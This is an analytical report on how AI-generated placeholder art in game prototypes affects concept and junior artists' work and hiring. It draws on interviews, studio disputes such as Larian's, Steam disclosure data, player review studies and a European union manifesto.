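Japanese recruiters say AI has reduced openings for background and prop artists, but a survey can't show at what point in a game's development a job disappears. Case reports and interviews can show this, though they cover only a few dozen studios. They are therefore better evidence of how AI pictures in a prototype change artists' work than of how often this happens.

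AI placeholders can affect hiring in four ways. A studio may never create a temporary or junior job making the early pictures. It may hire a concept artist later and ask them to copy an AI-generated picture. A small team may make a pitch it couldn't otherwise have afforded and hire artists with the money it wins. An artist's job may also become directing and correcting the tool.

### Why teams want pictures in a prototype

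Game developers often advise each other to build a greybox first and add art later. Unity's *The placeholder asset problem* (2026) argues that this advice distorts playtests, because players can't separate how a game looks from how it plays. For example, testers may call a textured character on a cobbled street more responsive than a grey capsule sliding across a flat plane, even if the movement code is identical. A team that tests only the capsule could spend weeks fixing controls that were fine.

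Unity's evidence for this is thin. The two versions are hypothetical, and the main real example is a 2012 talk by the developers Martin Jonasson and Petri Purho. They added screen shake, particles and smoother motion to a plain block-breaking game, and it felt different with the same physics. But they mostly added movement, so the talk doesn't show that a generated brick texture would have the same effect. Unity also sells AI asset generators and runs a shop for ready-made art, and it recommends both. For a playtest, it suggests at least clear silhouettes, colours that separate enemies from the background, and materials that players can tell apart. A designer could do most of this without an image tool. Unity accepts that grey boxes are still fine for testing a jump, laying out a level or trying an idea in its first week.

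The Australian developers interviewed in ScreenHub's *What local game developers really think about using GenAI artworks as ‘placeholders’* value crude placeholders because colleagues can see from them what a scene is for. While the artist Lucy Mutimer was busy drawing more than 30 joke pictures for a shooter, the designer Jack Wilson sketched a goldfish man so that the team could test one scene. Mutimer could tell from the sketch what the joke was. The team behind *Drăculești*, a visual novel about Dracula, once used Mr Bean as a placeholder for a typical British man. For emotional scenes, it sometimes uses only a dark square, which is enough to test the text and sound.

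Crude placeholders are also easy to spot. Mickey Krekelberg, who runs the studio Ghoulish, wants them ugly enough that the artists will refuse to ship the game with them. Another developer, T-Dog Extreme, recommends obvious colours such as magenta, since even Unity's default grey can go unnoticed. Polished AI pictures are easier to overlook, and several have ended up in released games.

ScreenHub's article is hostile to AI and quotes only critics, so it doesn't show how common these views are. The critics and Unity mostly have different audiences in mind. Wilson's goldfish was for colleagues who knew what the game was supposed to become, while Unity's cobbled street is for outsiders. A team could work with scribbles for months and generate textures just before an outside playtest.

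According to Mutimer, programmers, producers and designers often make the placeholders, so generating them may not take work from artists. But Unity also suggests buying asset packs from its shop, and some of that money goes to the people who made them. If a team generates a brick wall instead of buying one, an artist loses a sale that would not appear in payroll data or job adverts.

### Jobs that studios never create

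The earliest detailed evidence comes from Finland, where Vimpari, Kultima and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 game professionals for *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* in November and December 2022, a few months after image generators reached the public. Four were artists, three were art directors, and most of the rest were designers. Almost all used the tools for inspiration or to mock up ideas. Those in lead roles especially liked them for pitching ideas to clients or their own teams, and some had bypassed their artists to do so because there were too few of them, they were too busy, or involving them took too long.

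When a lead uses AI to make a pitch picture in ten minutes, nobody loses a job. This may only save a busy artist an interruption, but it may also mean the studio no longer hires a freelancer for two weeks. One art director thought a studio that used to hire five concept artists might now need only two or three. The participants who made hiring decisions agreed that studios could hire fewer artists, though some said they wouldn't for ethical reasons. One chief executive said they would always pay a person rather than use a machine. Vimpari and colleagues doubted that such intentions would survive commercial pressure.

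These forecasts came from a small group of people. Most were still only exploring the tools, and the researchers found half of the group through their own networks. The interviews are now mainly useful as a record of what managers expected before the tools were good enough to test those expectations.

Chinese studios adopted image tools quickly. In April 2023, Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported that an art studio in Chongqing had laid off five of its 15 character illustrators that year. Xu Yingying, an illustrator there, partly blamed AI and thought two people could now do the work of ten. Her estimate implies an 80% cut, but the studio cut a third of its illustrators. Xiao Di, an independent developer, said developers like him used to send illustration work to art studios but now saved money by generating characters and backdrops.

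A recruiter in Hangzhou, Leo Li, told Rest of World that illustrator jobs had fallen by about 70% in a year. Kotaku and others repeated the figure, but it's one person's estimate, and Li also blamed regulation and a slowing economy. The Chinese government had stopped licensing new games for months in 2021, which put thousands of developers out of business. Zigi Mo, who runs Huanxiong Studio in Chengdu, said the studio used AI but hadn't replaced anyone with it, because it could polish illustrations but couldn't come up with designs that met a client's specific needs. Current image tools follow instructions much better, so this reason for keeping artists is weaker now.

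Later interviews suggest that the losses continued, mainly at the outside companies that studios pay for art. *“Covertly Using” Generative AI in China’s Gaming Industry* (Guo and Wen, 2025) draws on interviews with nine people in the industry between 2023 and 2025. An artist at a small art outsourcing company said that it had laid off more than half its staff and might go bankrupt because clients were using AI instead. Two interviewees from game companies, one small and one large, said their part of the industry now used AI for simple assets that it had previously outsourced.

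A studio can therefore keep all its artists while its suppliers lose half of theirs. One of Guo and Wen's interviewees thought AI couldn't replace game workers yet because most of them also do harder tasks. This may be true of an artist with a varied job inside a studio, but it applies less to a company that only draws items such as treasure chests for other companies' games.

Most of these Chinese cases involve art that players see, such as posters, characters and props, rather than placeholders. They show that some studios stop ordering art once a tool is good enough. Studios will probably reach that point sooner with prototypes, because the art doesn't need to be as good, but they were already paying for less art at that stage.

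It's also hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused. China's game revenue fell by about 10% in 2022, and four of Guo and Wen's nine interviewees had lost jobs to project restructuring within about four years. A publishing manager told the researchers that companies never give AI as the reason for a layoff, because everyone uses it secretly.

### Copying a picture that already exists

An artist who joins after the prototype may find that the team has already settled on a design from a generated picture. In the British survey of illustrators, 36% of respondents said clients had hired them to copy an AI picture. A game team might look at the same generated portrait of a character for six months and then hire a concept artist to redraw the same character.

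Several game artists and developers say AI placeholder art makes the work harder. Mads Mackenzie, one of the developers of *Drăculești*, compares it to temporary music in film, where a director edits a scene to an existing piece and the composer then has to write something very similar. Mackenzie thinks artists feel less free to use their imagination when a placeholder already looks finished. Mutimer says a fully rendered picture takes away the art team's chance to try out ideas in rough form, as programmers and designers do. T-Dog Extreme adds that placeholders in conflicting styles can obscure the overall vision, and that their visual noise makes it hard to see what needs changing.

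Generated pictures can also contain details that nobody chose. One of Guo and Wen's interviewees said AI tends to put unnecessary detail in unimportant parts of a picture. If a captain's coat in the picture has three buckles, the artist has to find out whether the team wants them. Chinese art teams also can't simply paint over clients' reference pictures, because this could reveal confidential parts of a project, so they have to start again.

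Working from AI placeholder art can be both harder and worse paid. Suppose a concept artist spends two days on rough versions of a character and three days finishing the chosen one. An AI picture replaces the rough versions, but fixing its odd details adds a day to the finishing. The artist now has four days of work instead of five and has lost the part that many artists enjoy most.

Some people who give AI pictures to artists, but don't have to work from them themselves, think the pictures help. In the Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine art director described making dozens of Midjourney images for each article and discussing them with an editor before approaching illustrators. The art director said the images made the illustrators' work simpler too. A lead designer in the Finnish study expected artists to be "super happy" to receive a Midjourney picture that they could paint over. But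 a narrative designer in the same study described fixing such pictures as being an assistant to the AI, and found it "heartbreaking" to hand over the heart of an idea.

The effect of AI placeholder art on artists depends largely on whether they are allowed to discard it. An AI image that an artist can ignore is much like a photograph found through Google. If the studio has already used the image to win funding from a publisher, the artist probably has to stay close to it.

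### The dispute at Larian

Larian Studios, the Belgian developer of *Baldur's Gate 3*, announced its next game, *Divinity*, in December 2025. Within days, Bloomberg published an interview with Larian's chief executive, Swen Vincke. According to PC Gamer's *Baldur's Gate 3 developer Larian defends itself as fans react*, Bloomberg wrote that Larian had been "pushing hard" on generative AI, and that its developers often used it for exploring ideas, presentations, placeholder text and concept art. Vincke said the finished game would contain no AI art, writing or voices. Few people had noticed when he said earlier in the year that Larian used AI to generate mock levels for its designers and later replaced them with handmade art.

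This time many fans were angry. Selena Tobin, a junior environment artist on *Baldur's Gate 3*, wrote that she had loved working at Larian "until AI", and that its artists didn't need AI to come up with ideas. Vincke had told Bloomberg that staff were more or less happy with how Larian used the technology. Aftermath's *I Don't Think Larian's CEO Understands How Art Is Made* questioned that claim. Carcasole (2025) reports in *Larian Studios CEO Says "A Lot Has Become Lost in Translation"* that game writers used the occasion to criticise Larian's hiring practices. Daniel Vávra, a founder of the Czech developer Warhorse, defended Larian and said that everyone else was doing the same.

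Vincke replied that Larian wasn't replacing concept artists with AI. The studio had 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. He objected to the phrase "develop concept art". Larian's artists used AI to explore references, as they used Google and art books, and sometimes to make a rough outline of a composition, which they then replaced with original work. In April, Vincke had said that when Larian needed more concept art, it hired 15 concept artists.

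Bloomberg's reporter then published a rough transcript of part of the interview, which GamesRadar+ summarised. In it, Vincke says Larian has about 30 concept artists, not 23. Larian had recently bought a small concept art company at a time when, Vincke said, others were cutting back on such companies and turning to AI. The higher number may include the new company's staff, but the reports don't explain the difference. Vincke also said that AI let people try more things but didn't make development faster.

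In a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2026, Vincke announced that Larian would stop using generative AI during concept art development, so that nobody could doubt where the art came from. Other departments would keep experimenting with it, hoping to try out ideas faster. Carcasole reports in *Larian Studios Will “Refrain From Using GenAI Tools” to Develop Concept Art* that the writing director, Adam Smith, said generated placeholder text was no better than a simple stub. He said the best results of a small trial had scored three out of ten, while his own worst first drafts were at least a four.

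Vincke promised that *Divinity* would contain no AI art, but he left open using AI in later games, saying that if Larian ever used it to make game assets, it would train the model on the studio's own data. Nobody can check either statement yet, because Larian still has a lot of work to do on *Divinity*, according to GamesRadar+'s *Baldur's Gate 3 boss says there's still "a lot of work"*.

Larian's case shows that a studio can use AI in early development and hire concept artists at the same time. Fifteen hires is a lot for a team of 23 or 30. But Larian was expanding after a recent, enormous success, so it might have hired just as many without AI, or more. Buying a company also moves existing jobs to a new employer, although the purchase may have saved some of them if that company was losing clients.

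Larian's way of working may also explain why its artists kept their jobs. Its level designers used generated assets in place of plain boxes, which artists had never been paid to make. Its concept artists chose whether to use the tool and could discard its output. A studio whose managers generate the pictures themselves might get a very different result.

### Pitches that small teams couldn't afford

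Generated art may also help small teams get started. An art director in the Finnish study expected them to make larger and better-looking games. Studio heads in Asia and the United States also thought AI could help smaller studios, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023). These were expectations and don't show what has happened to artists' jobs.

The closest documented case is a job advert, *AI-Assisted Concept / Production Artist*, in which Hit Box Games seeks a freelancer for a horror game about rock music. The game so far has a story and an early prototype. The artist would clean up and redraw rough AI-assisted images and help turn the prototype into a stronger pitch demo. The small team therefore used generated images to start the project, then sought a paid artist before the demo had won any funding.

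The advert doesn't show what the team would have done without AI. It might have hired a concept artist earlier and for longer, or never started the game. The work is temporary and begins with a short paid trial. If a publisher funds the game, the team will need many more artists, so the pitch could create far more work than the tool removed. Otherwise, one freelancer will have had a few weeks of paid work.

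A small team can instead keep generated art in the finished game and skip hiring an artist. Xiao Di, one of the developers who used to buy illustrations from art studios, had a game due for release in April 2023 with some AI-generated characters. The game is about a depressed artist in a world taken over by AI. If players accept generated art in the finished game, a small team has little reason to hire an artist after the prototype.

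Many small teams don't want AI pictures at all. *It creates lesser games* (GamesRadar+, 2026) reports on roughly two dozen independent developers who avoid generative AI, for reasons including damage to their reputation, legal risks they can't afford, harm to entry-level developers and the impracticality of the tools. The article relies on the reporter's own interviews, so it doesn't show how many independent developers use AI. Worries about who owns generated art could also lead to jobs for artists, because a team that pitches a game with AI pictures may have to replace them all before selling it.

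Any advantage from a better-looking pitch should also shrink as such pitches become more common, because a publisher with a fixed budget will still fund the same number of games.

### Directing and correcting the tool

Some studios now advertise for artists whose main job is to work on AI output. "Violet", a pseudonymous source quoted in *AI Is Already Taking Jobs in the Video Game Industry* (2024), said a studio can save money by having an art director prompt a tool and a few artists clean up the results, instead of paying expensive concept artists. The Hit Box advert is for similar clean-up work, though it also involves original concepts. In the job advertised in Talentgrator's *AI Concept Artist* (2026), for work on slot games, the artist handles more of the process.

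| | Hit Box Games | Talentgrator |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Freelance and remote, after a short paid trial | Full-time and remote, with paid holiday |
| Experience | Mid-level, with game concept art a plus | At least two years as a concept or 2D artist in games |
| Work on AI pictures | Redraw them, remove errors and keep the style consistent | Write prompts, generate pictures and paint over them |
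| Other drawing | Original concepts and reference sheets for 3D artists | Sketches, colour variations and polished final concepts |

Both employers want someone who can already draw. Autor and Thompson's argument implied that automating the drawing would leave junior work that people without art training could learn quickly, but these adverts suggest otherwise for concept art. It takes training to notice that a strap on a costume leads nowhere, and to redraw it so that it matches twenty other pictures and a 3D artist can build it. Correcting AI art therefore seems to be a job for experienced artists, not a simpler version of the old job for beginners.

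Beginners may be worse off as a result. Neither advert is for a junior role, and the three similar openings that the job site listed beside Hit Box's were all for mid-level or senior people. Five adverts are too few to show much, but they are consistent with Japanese recruiters' reports of growing demand for senior art directors who can correct AI output.

The adverts also leave out pay, and correction work can pay badly. Amber Yu, a Chinese freelancer in the Rest of World report, used to earn 3,000 to 7,000 yuan ($430 to $1,000) for a game poster. By 2023, clients were offering a tenth of that to fix the lighting and body parts in AI-generated posters. Yu once spent a week on a poster. If that was a five-day week, she would have to finish ten fixes in the same time, or one every half day, to earn as much.

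Generative AI can mean longer hours for employed artists. A game artist in Guangdong told Rest of World that colleagues used to draw one scene or character a day and could now produce 40 for their bosses to choose from. Many stayed late to produce more because they feared layoffs. At two minutes each, an art director would need 80 minutes to review all 40, so part of the work moves to the highest-paid person on the team.

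Correcting a picture doesn't always save time, however. Some of Guo and Wen's interviewees described tests in which making a whole picture with AI took much longer than drawing it, because each change to the prompt made the result stranger. Two others blamed poor prompting for such failures. OpenAI's newer tools are better at changing one part of a picture without altering the rest, so these failures should become less common.

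Several of Guo and Wen's interviewees had colleagues who resigned over their company's push to use AI, but the companies often kept using those artists' earlier work to train models. Most artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey never use generative AI, so employers who want AI skills might have fewer candidates and more reason to raise pay. The reports from China don't show this happening, probably because many artists there were already competing for few jobs.

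### What a study of hiring would need

No study found so far measures how many artists studios hire before and after they adopt AI placeholders. In 2023, Vimpari and colleagues called for research that follows professionals over time. The closest to this is Guo and Wen's follow-up interviews in early 2025, which tracked the use of AI but not the number of artists. They found that some people who hadn't used generative AI at first had since taken up several tools.

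A useful dataset would follow individual game projects. It would record when each team first used a generated picture and whether an artist, a programmer or an asset shop would otherwise have supplied it. It would also record whether the project was greenlit and how many hours of art it then used. The hours should cover freelancers and outside art studios as well as employees, since the Chinese reports suggest that suppliers lose work first. The dataset should also separate junior from senior artists. Otherwise, a studio that replaced two beginners with two experienced artists who correct generated pictures would appear unchanged.

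Studios that use AI differ from those that don't in ways that affect hiring. Fortune (2025) names the soaring cost of making games as the main reason for layoffs. *Inside the game industry lay-offs* (Combrinck, 2026) adds overhiring during the pandemic, the global slowdown and companies' preference for investing in AI. A studio that runs short of money may start using image tools and stop hiring at the same time, and a simple comparison would attribute the hiring stop to the tools. A better comparison would use a publisher that allowed or banned AI placeholders at all its studios on the same date, because the timing would depend less on each studio's finances.

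Secret use of AI placeholders in the comparison group would also make the study underestimate their effect. Suppose AI placeholders cut junior hiring by 30%, and 30% of the studios in the comparison group use them secretly. Hiring in that group would fall by 9%, so the measured effect would be 21 points instead of 30. Guo and Wen's interviewees describe secrecy as normal in China, so anonymous records from the tools might be more reliable than asking managers.

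The sample would have to be large because individual studios hire so few people. If a studio hires an average of two junior artists a year and its hires are independent of one another, it will hire none in about 14% of years by chance. One studio that stops hiring juniors after buying a Midjourney subscription is therefore weak evidence. A study using one year of data before and one year after would need roughly 235 studios in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if hiring fell from 2 a year to 1.5. Hiring comes in bursts, so the number needed is probably higher.

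A publisher could instead run an experiment in which it randomly assigns half of its prototypes to use AI pictures and the rest to use grey boxes, then records which ones it greenlights and how much art each needs. This would show whether generated art helps a prototype win approval, but not whether it leads to more games. If the publisher funds four games a year in any case, every extra AI prototype it approves replaces a greybox one. Researchers would have to compare the publisher's total art spending with that of other publishers, and wait for the games to go through production.

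## Player reaction, disclosure rules and union demands

If studios replace every AI placeholder before release, someone still gets paid to make the final art. But replacing a picture that already looks good costs money, so artists can't rely much on a studio's intention to do it. Objections from players, labels in shops and union campaigns could all make AI art more expensive to leave in. However, players and shops mostly react to what a studio releases, and AI placeholders start reducing artists' work long before then.

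### Paintings left in a public demo

Panache Digital Games, the studio of *Assassin's Creed* creator Patrice Désilets, revealed its witchcraft adventure *1666: Amsterdam* at Summer Game Fest in June 2026 and released a free prologue on Steam, where players soon noticed AI-generated paintings. Walker (2026), in *1666*, quotes the studio's apology of 9 June. Panache said its team of over a dozen artists had checked the pictures and found that "early versions" of some portraits and marketing images had ended up in the release. It promised to replace them soon with human-made art and to use no AI-generated assets in the full game.

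Désilets gave a fuller account in August, according to GamesRadar+'s *With gen AI assets cut from Assassin's Creed creator's new game demo*. He said the team had been small two or three years earlier, and that AI could produce 75 variations of an idea in three seconds, which no group of illustrators could do. The pictures stayed in the game for so long that the team "didn't even realize it was AI anymore". After the complaints, Désilets had an illustrator deal with the pictures, and he says all the paintings are now "real ones".

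The two explanations differ slightly. "Early versions" suggests that the team planned to replace the pictures. But Désilets also said the team hadn't retouched some of them enough, which suggests that it had planned to paint over some of the AI art and keep it. Retouching a portrait might take an artist an hour, and painting a new one might take a day or more, so the complaints probably created some extra work for the illustrator.

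Replacing the AI art didn't bring back any earlier work. Désilets says in GamesRadar+'s *After AI backlash, Assassin's Creed creator says 1666* that the team used AI mostly "in conception and pre-production". A better-funded studio might have paid a concept artist to make the variations. Panache already employed artists who could make the replacements, so nothing suggests that it hired anyone new before the game went on sale unfinished on 25 August.

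### A patched texture and two withdrawn awards

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game from the French studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025 with a few AI-generated placeholder textures still in it. Players spotted them, and Sandfall replaced them within five days. The studio later said that some staff had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make temporary textures, and that its quality checks had missed the ones that remained.

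In December 2025 the game won Game of the Year at The Game Awards, the industry's best-known ceremony. It then won Game of the Year and Debut Game at the much smaller Indie Game Awards, whose organisers withdrew both prizes within days because they don't accept games made with generative AI. Sandfall had agreed when it entered that it had used none, but confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had.

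The dispute was partly about honesty on the entry form and partly about whether a rule on AI should cover images that are no longer in the game. The organisers acknowledged that Sandfall had removed the textures, but their rule covered development as well as the finished product. Such a rule gives studios a reason to avoid AI at every stage, but also a reason not to disclose it, because a studio that used hundreds of AI placeholders, replaced them all and never mentioned them would probably have kept its prizes.

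Sandfall says the textures that replaced the AI placeholders were the ones it had always meant to use. If its artists had made them before release, the placeholders left in the game took no work away from them. Whether AI art causes a public scandal is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone lost a job.

### How a temporary picture becomes permanent

The first way is that people forget the art is temporary. Someone generates a portrait for a prototype and puts it in the game's files without marking it as a placeholder. Colleagues get used to seeing it, and the person who made it may leave. Somebody then copies it into a trailer or a shop page. Testers look for things that are broken, so they are unlikely to report a portrait that looks good. Walker, like several of the Australian developers, prefers crude placeholders for this reason.

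Even careful checks can miss a few pictures in a large game. Suppose a game contains 300 placeholders and its checks catch each one with a probability of 99%. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If the placeholders are so ugly that the checks catch 99.99% of them, the chance falls to about 3%. A studio could get a similar result with AI pictures by tagging every generated file as "temporary" and setting its software to block any public build that contains one. So studios can prevent leftovers cheaply if they want to.

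A team may also decide to leave generated pictures in the game. As release approaches, it might still have 40 of them, little money and no complaints from playtesters. It had always planned to replace them, but the same money could fix bugs or pay for a translation. Walker suspects that many "accidents" are attempts to see what players will accept. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a team forgot a picture or chose to keep it, because the game looks the same either way.

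The distinction matters for artists because public anger mainly discourages carelessness. A studio that left in a few AI images by mistake will apologise and replace them, but one that has decided to keep its AI art can disclose it and accept the criticism.

### What Steam's rule covers

Valve, which owns Steam, has required AI disclosure since January 2024. Developers must state whether they used generative AI during development, explain how, and separate content made in advance from content that the game generates while people play (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026, *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*).

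Valve narrowed its disclosure rule in January 2026, according to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026). Developers must now disclose generative AI only when it is used to create content that ships with the game, and AI-powered development tools are exempt. A studio therefore does not have to disclose a generated portrait that appears only in an internal prototype, but it does if the portrait is still there at release. A generated portrait that an artist has painted over probably also requires disclosure, because AI helped make something players see, but the developer makes that judgment when filling in the form.

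The disclosure rule encourages studios to replace AI images before release, but not to avoid using them earlier in development. It may therefore protect illustrators who make the final art, but it does nothing for concept artists who would have drawn the early versions. Studios also don't need the label if an artist copies an AI design by hand, even though the tool generated the composition.

Chen (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, cites a March 2026 GamesIndustry.biz survey in which 88.4% of game workers supported AI disclosure. Close to half opposed limiting it to content that players see, which Chen reads as a sign of pressure for stricter requirements.

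### How many games disclose AI

About 20% of the games released on Steam in 2025 disclosed using generative AI, according to figures from the analytics firm Totally Human Media cited in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026). The total number of games with this disclosure rose from about 1,000 in April 2024 to 10,258 in November 2025. Bazzaz and Cooper put the 2025 share at 10.3%, but their list is probably incomplete, because it contains 5,970 games and they report that more than 10,000 had the disclosure by February 2026.

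The share has risen quickly since then. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community analysis of 63,600 releases, in which 1.7% of new games disclosed AI in January 2024 and 49.9% did in October 2026. The share rose this year even though Valve had narrowed the rule, which by itself should have lowered it. *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* (Washenko, 2026) reports that about a fifth of the demos at Steam Next Fest, a regular online showcase for upcoming games, carried a disclosure in June. Developers who take part in a showcase may put more work into their games than the average newcomer to Steam. *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* (Dent, 2026) reports that Valve changed its rules to clear a backlog of approvals caused by the volume of new games, many of them made with AI.

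These counts are a minimum for AI use, because developers report on themselves and Valve enforces the rule loosely. Some developers hide their use of AI, and others don't know that a contractor used an image tool. Since January 2026, the rule has also allowed developers to leave out AI placeholders that they replaced.

However, the disclosure counts aren't a minimum for AI art, because they include other uses of AI. Madanamootoo and Alla report that 60% of disclosures concern visual assets, and the rest cover things like voices and translation. If that proportion held for 2025's releases, about 12% of them disclosed using AI for visual assets.

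The counts also don't measure artists' jobs. They treat a game with one generated icon the same as a game whose art is all generated. A solo developer who could never have paid an artist adds a game to the count without taking work from anyone. A large studio that replaced four junior concept artists with an image tool matters more for employment, but its game isn't counted if the studio redraws the results.

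### What the Steam reviews show

Bazzaz and Cooper analysed 508,192 English-language Steam reviews, in which each reviewer either recommends a game or doesn't. They compared games that disclose generative AI with games tagged for procedural generation, an older technique in which a developer's own rules build levels or worlds.

| Share of reviewers who recommend the game | Procedural generation | Disclosed generative AI | Gap in points |
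|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 86.3% | 68.4% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% | 33.0 |
| Games sold unfinished, in Early Access | 85.8% | 77.8% | 8.0 |
| Fully released games | 86.8% | 65.7% | 21.1 |
| Reviewers who had played at least two hours | 91.0% | 79.5% | 11.5 |

The gap is much smaller for paid games, which are also more likely to have a budget for artists. When Bazzaz and Cooper controlled for price, Early Access and playing time, the odds of a recommendation were still 37% lower for games that disclose AI. If 87% of reviewers would otherwise recommend a game, that reduces the share to about 81%.

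Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI-disclosing games mention AI, and 49.5% of those recommend the game. The remaining reviewers must therefore recommend it about

(68.4 − 0.047 × 49.5) / 0.953 ≈ 69.3%

of the time. Removing every review that mentions AI narrows the gap with procedural games from 17.9 points to about 17. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who don't mention AI at all. Some of them may dislike AI pictures without saying so or recognising them, but many are probably reacting to weak games.

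This is a serious confound, because developers with little money or experience have the most reason to use AI. Their games might have had dull levels and clumsy controls even if they had drawn all the art themselves. Using procedural games as a comparison group makes the problem worse, since they cost more on average ($14.70 against $10.23 for paid games) and many belong to genres with devoted fans. The regression doesn't control for budget, genre or the developer's experience.

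The written comments are better evidence that some players care about artists. Three coders studied 600 reviews that mention AI. Some reviewers enjoyed the game but gave it a thumbs-down in protest, and some said they would accept worse art if a person had made it. "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support," one wrote. Others treated AI art in Early Access games as a placeholder and gave the developer the benefit of the doubt. The researchers deliberately made 70% of the sample negative reviews, so it can't show how common each view is.

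Wiesinger and colleagues tried a closer comparison, using 50,153 reviews of 602 games with and without the label, drawn from the same Steam categories. They then kept only games with at least 30 negative reviews, which left just 19 games without the label. In the negative reviews, words related to criticism of AI appeared at a rate of 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for the others. The difference of about five points has a confidence interval from −3 to +13, so it could easily be due to chance. The word list includes "lazy" and "soulless", which players also use about games without AI, and this probably explains the high rate for unlabelled games.

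Madanamootoo and Alla reused the game lists that Wiesinger and colleagues had published, so the two studies aren't independent. The median share of positive reviews was 85.9% for 86 games that disclose AI and 97.8% for 54 games that don't. Every game in the second group scored above 80%, so that group consists of unusually popular games, and Madanamootoo and Alla therefore don't interpret the gap as an effect of AI. They emphasise that 85.9% is a good score by Steam's standards. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI planning tools to game developers and has an interest in that conclusion, but the criticism of the comparison group is sound.

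A better test would compare a game's reviews before and after its developer added the label. If the share of positive reviews fell right afterward and the developer had changed nothing else, the label would be a likely cause. Madanamootoo and Alla's data include 80 games from before 2024 that added the label later, but neither study reports this comparison.

Some people who pay for pictures accept AI-generated ones. Goldberg and Lam found that total sales on a stock image site rose after it allowed AI images. A business that licenses a picture of a tennis ball needs it to fill a space on a web page, whereas a player has bought the art as part of the game and may see a generated portrait as a sign that the developer didn't care. Players do still buy games that disclose AI use, and Madanamootoo and Alla put those games' combined gross revenue at about $660 million.

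### When replacing AI art pays for itself

A studio that has decided to keep its AI pictures will change its mind if the label costs more than the artist. If the replacements cost C, the game is expected to earn R, and the label would reduce earnings by a share s, replacing the pictures pays when

s × R > C.

Replacing 40 pieces of art at $150 each would cost $6,000. A developer that expects a game to earn $1 million should replace them if the label would reduce those earnings by more than 0.6%. For a game expected to earn $10,000, the threshold is 60%.

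Most games on Steam are much closer to the second case. Madanamootoo and Alla cite estimates that only about 300 of the more than 20,000 games released in 2025 grossed over $1 million and that about half earned effectively nothing. Player pressure should therefore affect the few successful games and have little effect on the rest. Chen's finding that games with over 1,000 reviews are less likely to carry an AI disclosure fits this, though larger studios may also be better at hiding AI use. The successful games probably account for most of the paid art work, so the pressure may protect more work than the share of games with AI disclosures suggests.

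The value of s is unknown because none of these studies measures how the label affects sales. It may also be changing, because a player who refuses to buy labelled games would have skipped one new release in five last year and would now skip about half. Replacing the AI pictures removes the label only if the game has no AI voices, music or text, so a studio that wants to keep its AI translation has less reason to pay an illustrator.

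### The unions' manifesto

Steam's label doesn't cover AI sketches that a team throws away, and most player anger isn't about them. A group of European unions wants to change how studios make games from the start of development. IWGB Game Workers, a British union branch, wrote the manifesto *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry* (2026) with Irish, Spanish and Italian worker organisations. Parker's *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers* (2026) also lists French and German unions, and reports that delegates from all six organisations met in Manchester on 16 November.

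The manifesto covers anything players experience in the released game, which is roughly what Steam's rule covers. It also covers material players never see, and its examples include early concept art and reference materials. An AI mood board for a concept artist would count as unseen material, as would an AI placeholder portrait that an artist later repaints.

The manifesto's recommendations apply to both. *生成AI”関連の共同マニフェストを欧州のゲーム労組などが公開* (松本, 2026) summarises them as calling on workers to avoid generative AI as far as possible, employers not to force anyone to use it, and players to support games made without it. According to Parker, the unions also want workers to decide "when, where and how" to use the tools. *GenAI does not create, it appropriates* (Kerr, 2026) describes the manifesto as a demand for regulation.

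The unions argue that artists who are formally free to refuse AI often can't do so in practice, because if a manager sets deadlines on the assumption that artists use it, those who refuse will miss them. They also say that junior jobs have declined markedly because studios give AI the tasks that juniors used to do. The manifesto includes no figures for that decline, but the claim is consistent with what Japanese recruiters report about background and prop artists.

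A right to refuse AI would protect an employed concept artist whose boss wants forty pictures a day. It would do less for people the studio hasn't hired, because an art director, who is also a worker, may choose to generate the rough versions that a junior would have drawn. The unions' advice to avoid the tools covers this case, but it depends on the director choosing to follow it.

Gulczyński (2026), in *Europejskie związki zawodowe opublikowały manifest przeciw AI*, a report in the Polish magazine *CD-Action*, writes that the unions also worry about studios becoming dependent on AI tools. The companies that own the tools will decide their price and availability, so a studio that depends on them may be in trouble later. This would matter most to artists if a studio had stopped training juniors and the tools then became expensive.

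### The studios' objections

Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, is the most prominent critic of disclosure. He calls Steam's AI disclosures irresponsible, compares the label to a scarlet letter and argues that it makes success much harder for a developer (Koselke, 2026). Bazzaz and Cooper report his earlier argument that labels make no sense because AI will be involved in nearly all future games. Epic runs a shop that competes with Steam, so Sweeney isn't neutral about Valve's rules. His earlier argument is still reasonable, since buyers couldn't use a warning that appeared on every game to tell games apart. But it doesn't apply to a label that distinguishes generated art from AI help with code.

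Developers don't all agree with Sweeney. GamesRadar+'s *Steam’s required AI disclosure is the right move* reports on several who support Valve's rule.

Small studios have a stronger objection, which is that a limit on early AI art would leave them unable to afford to start some games. Madanamootoo and Alla report that early-stage investment in game companies fell by about 85% between its 2021 peak and late 2025, and that 86% of solo developers mainly fund themselves. A self-funded developer who gives up AI sketches will probably use grey boxes rather than hire a concept artist. The argument is much weaker for a studio that already employs artists. Madanamootoo and Alla concede that AI may increase the number of projects while reducing the paid work in each.

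Larger studios mostly justify using AI by saying that it speeds up production. *CD-Action* reported in November that the makers of *Crimson Desert*, who had earlier apologised for using AI, were turning to it for this reason. An apology for AI art therefore doesn't mean a studio will avoid it for long. Larian, by contrast, stopped using AI in concept art after its fans complained, which shows that fan pressure can change pre-production when a studio has talked openly about its methods.

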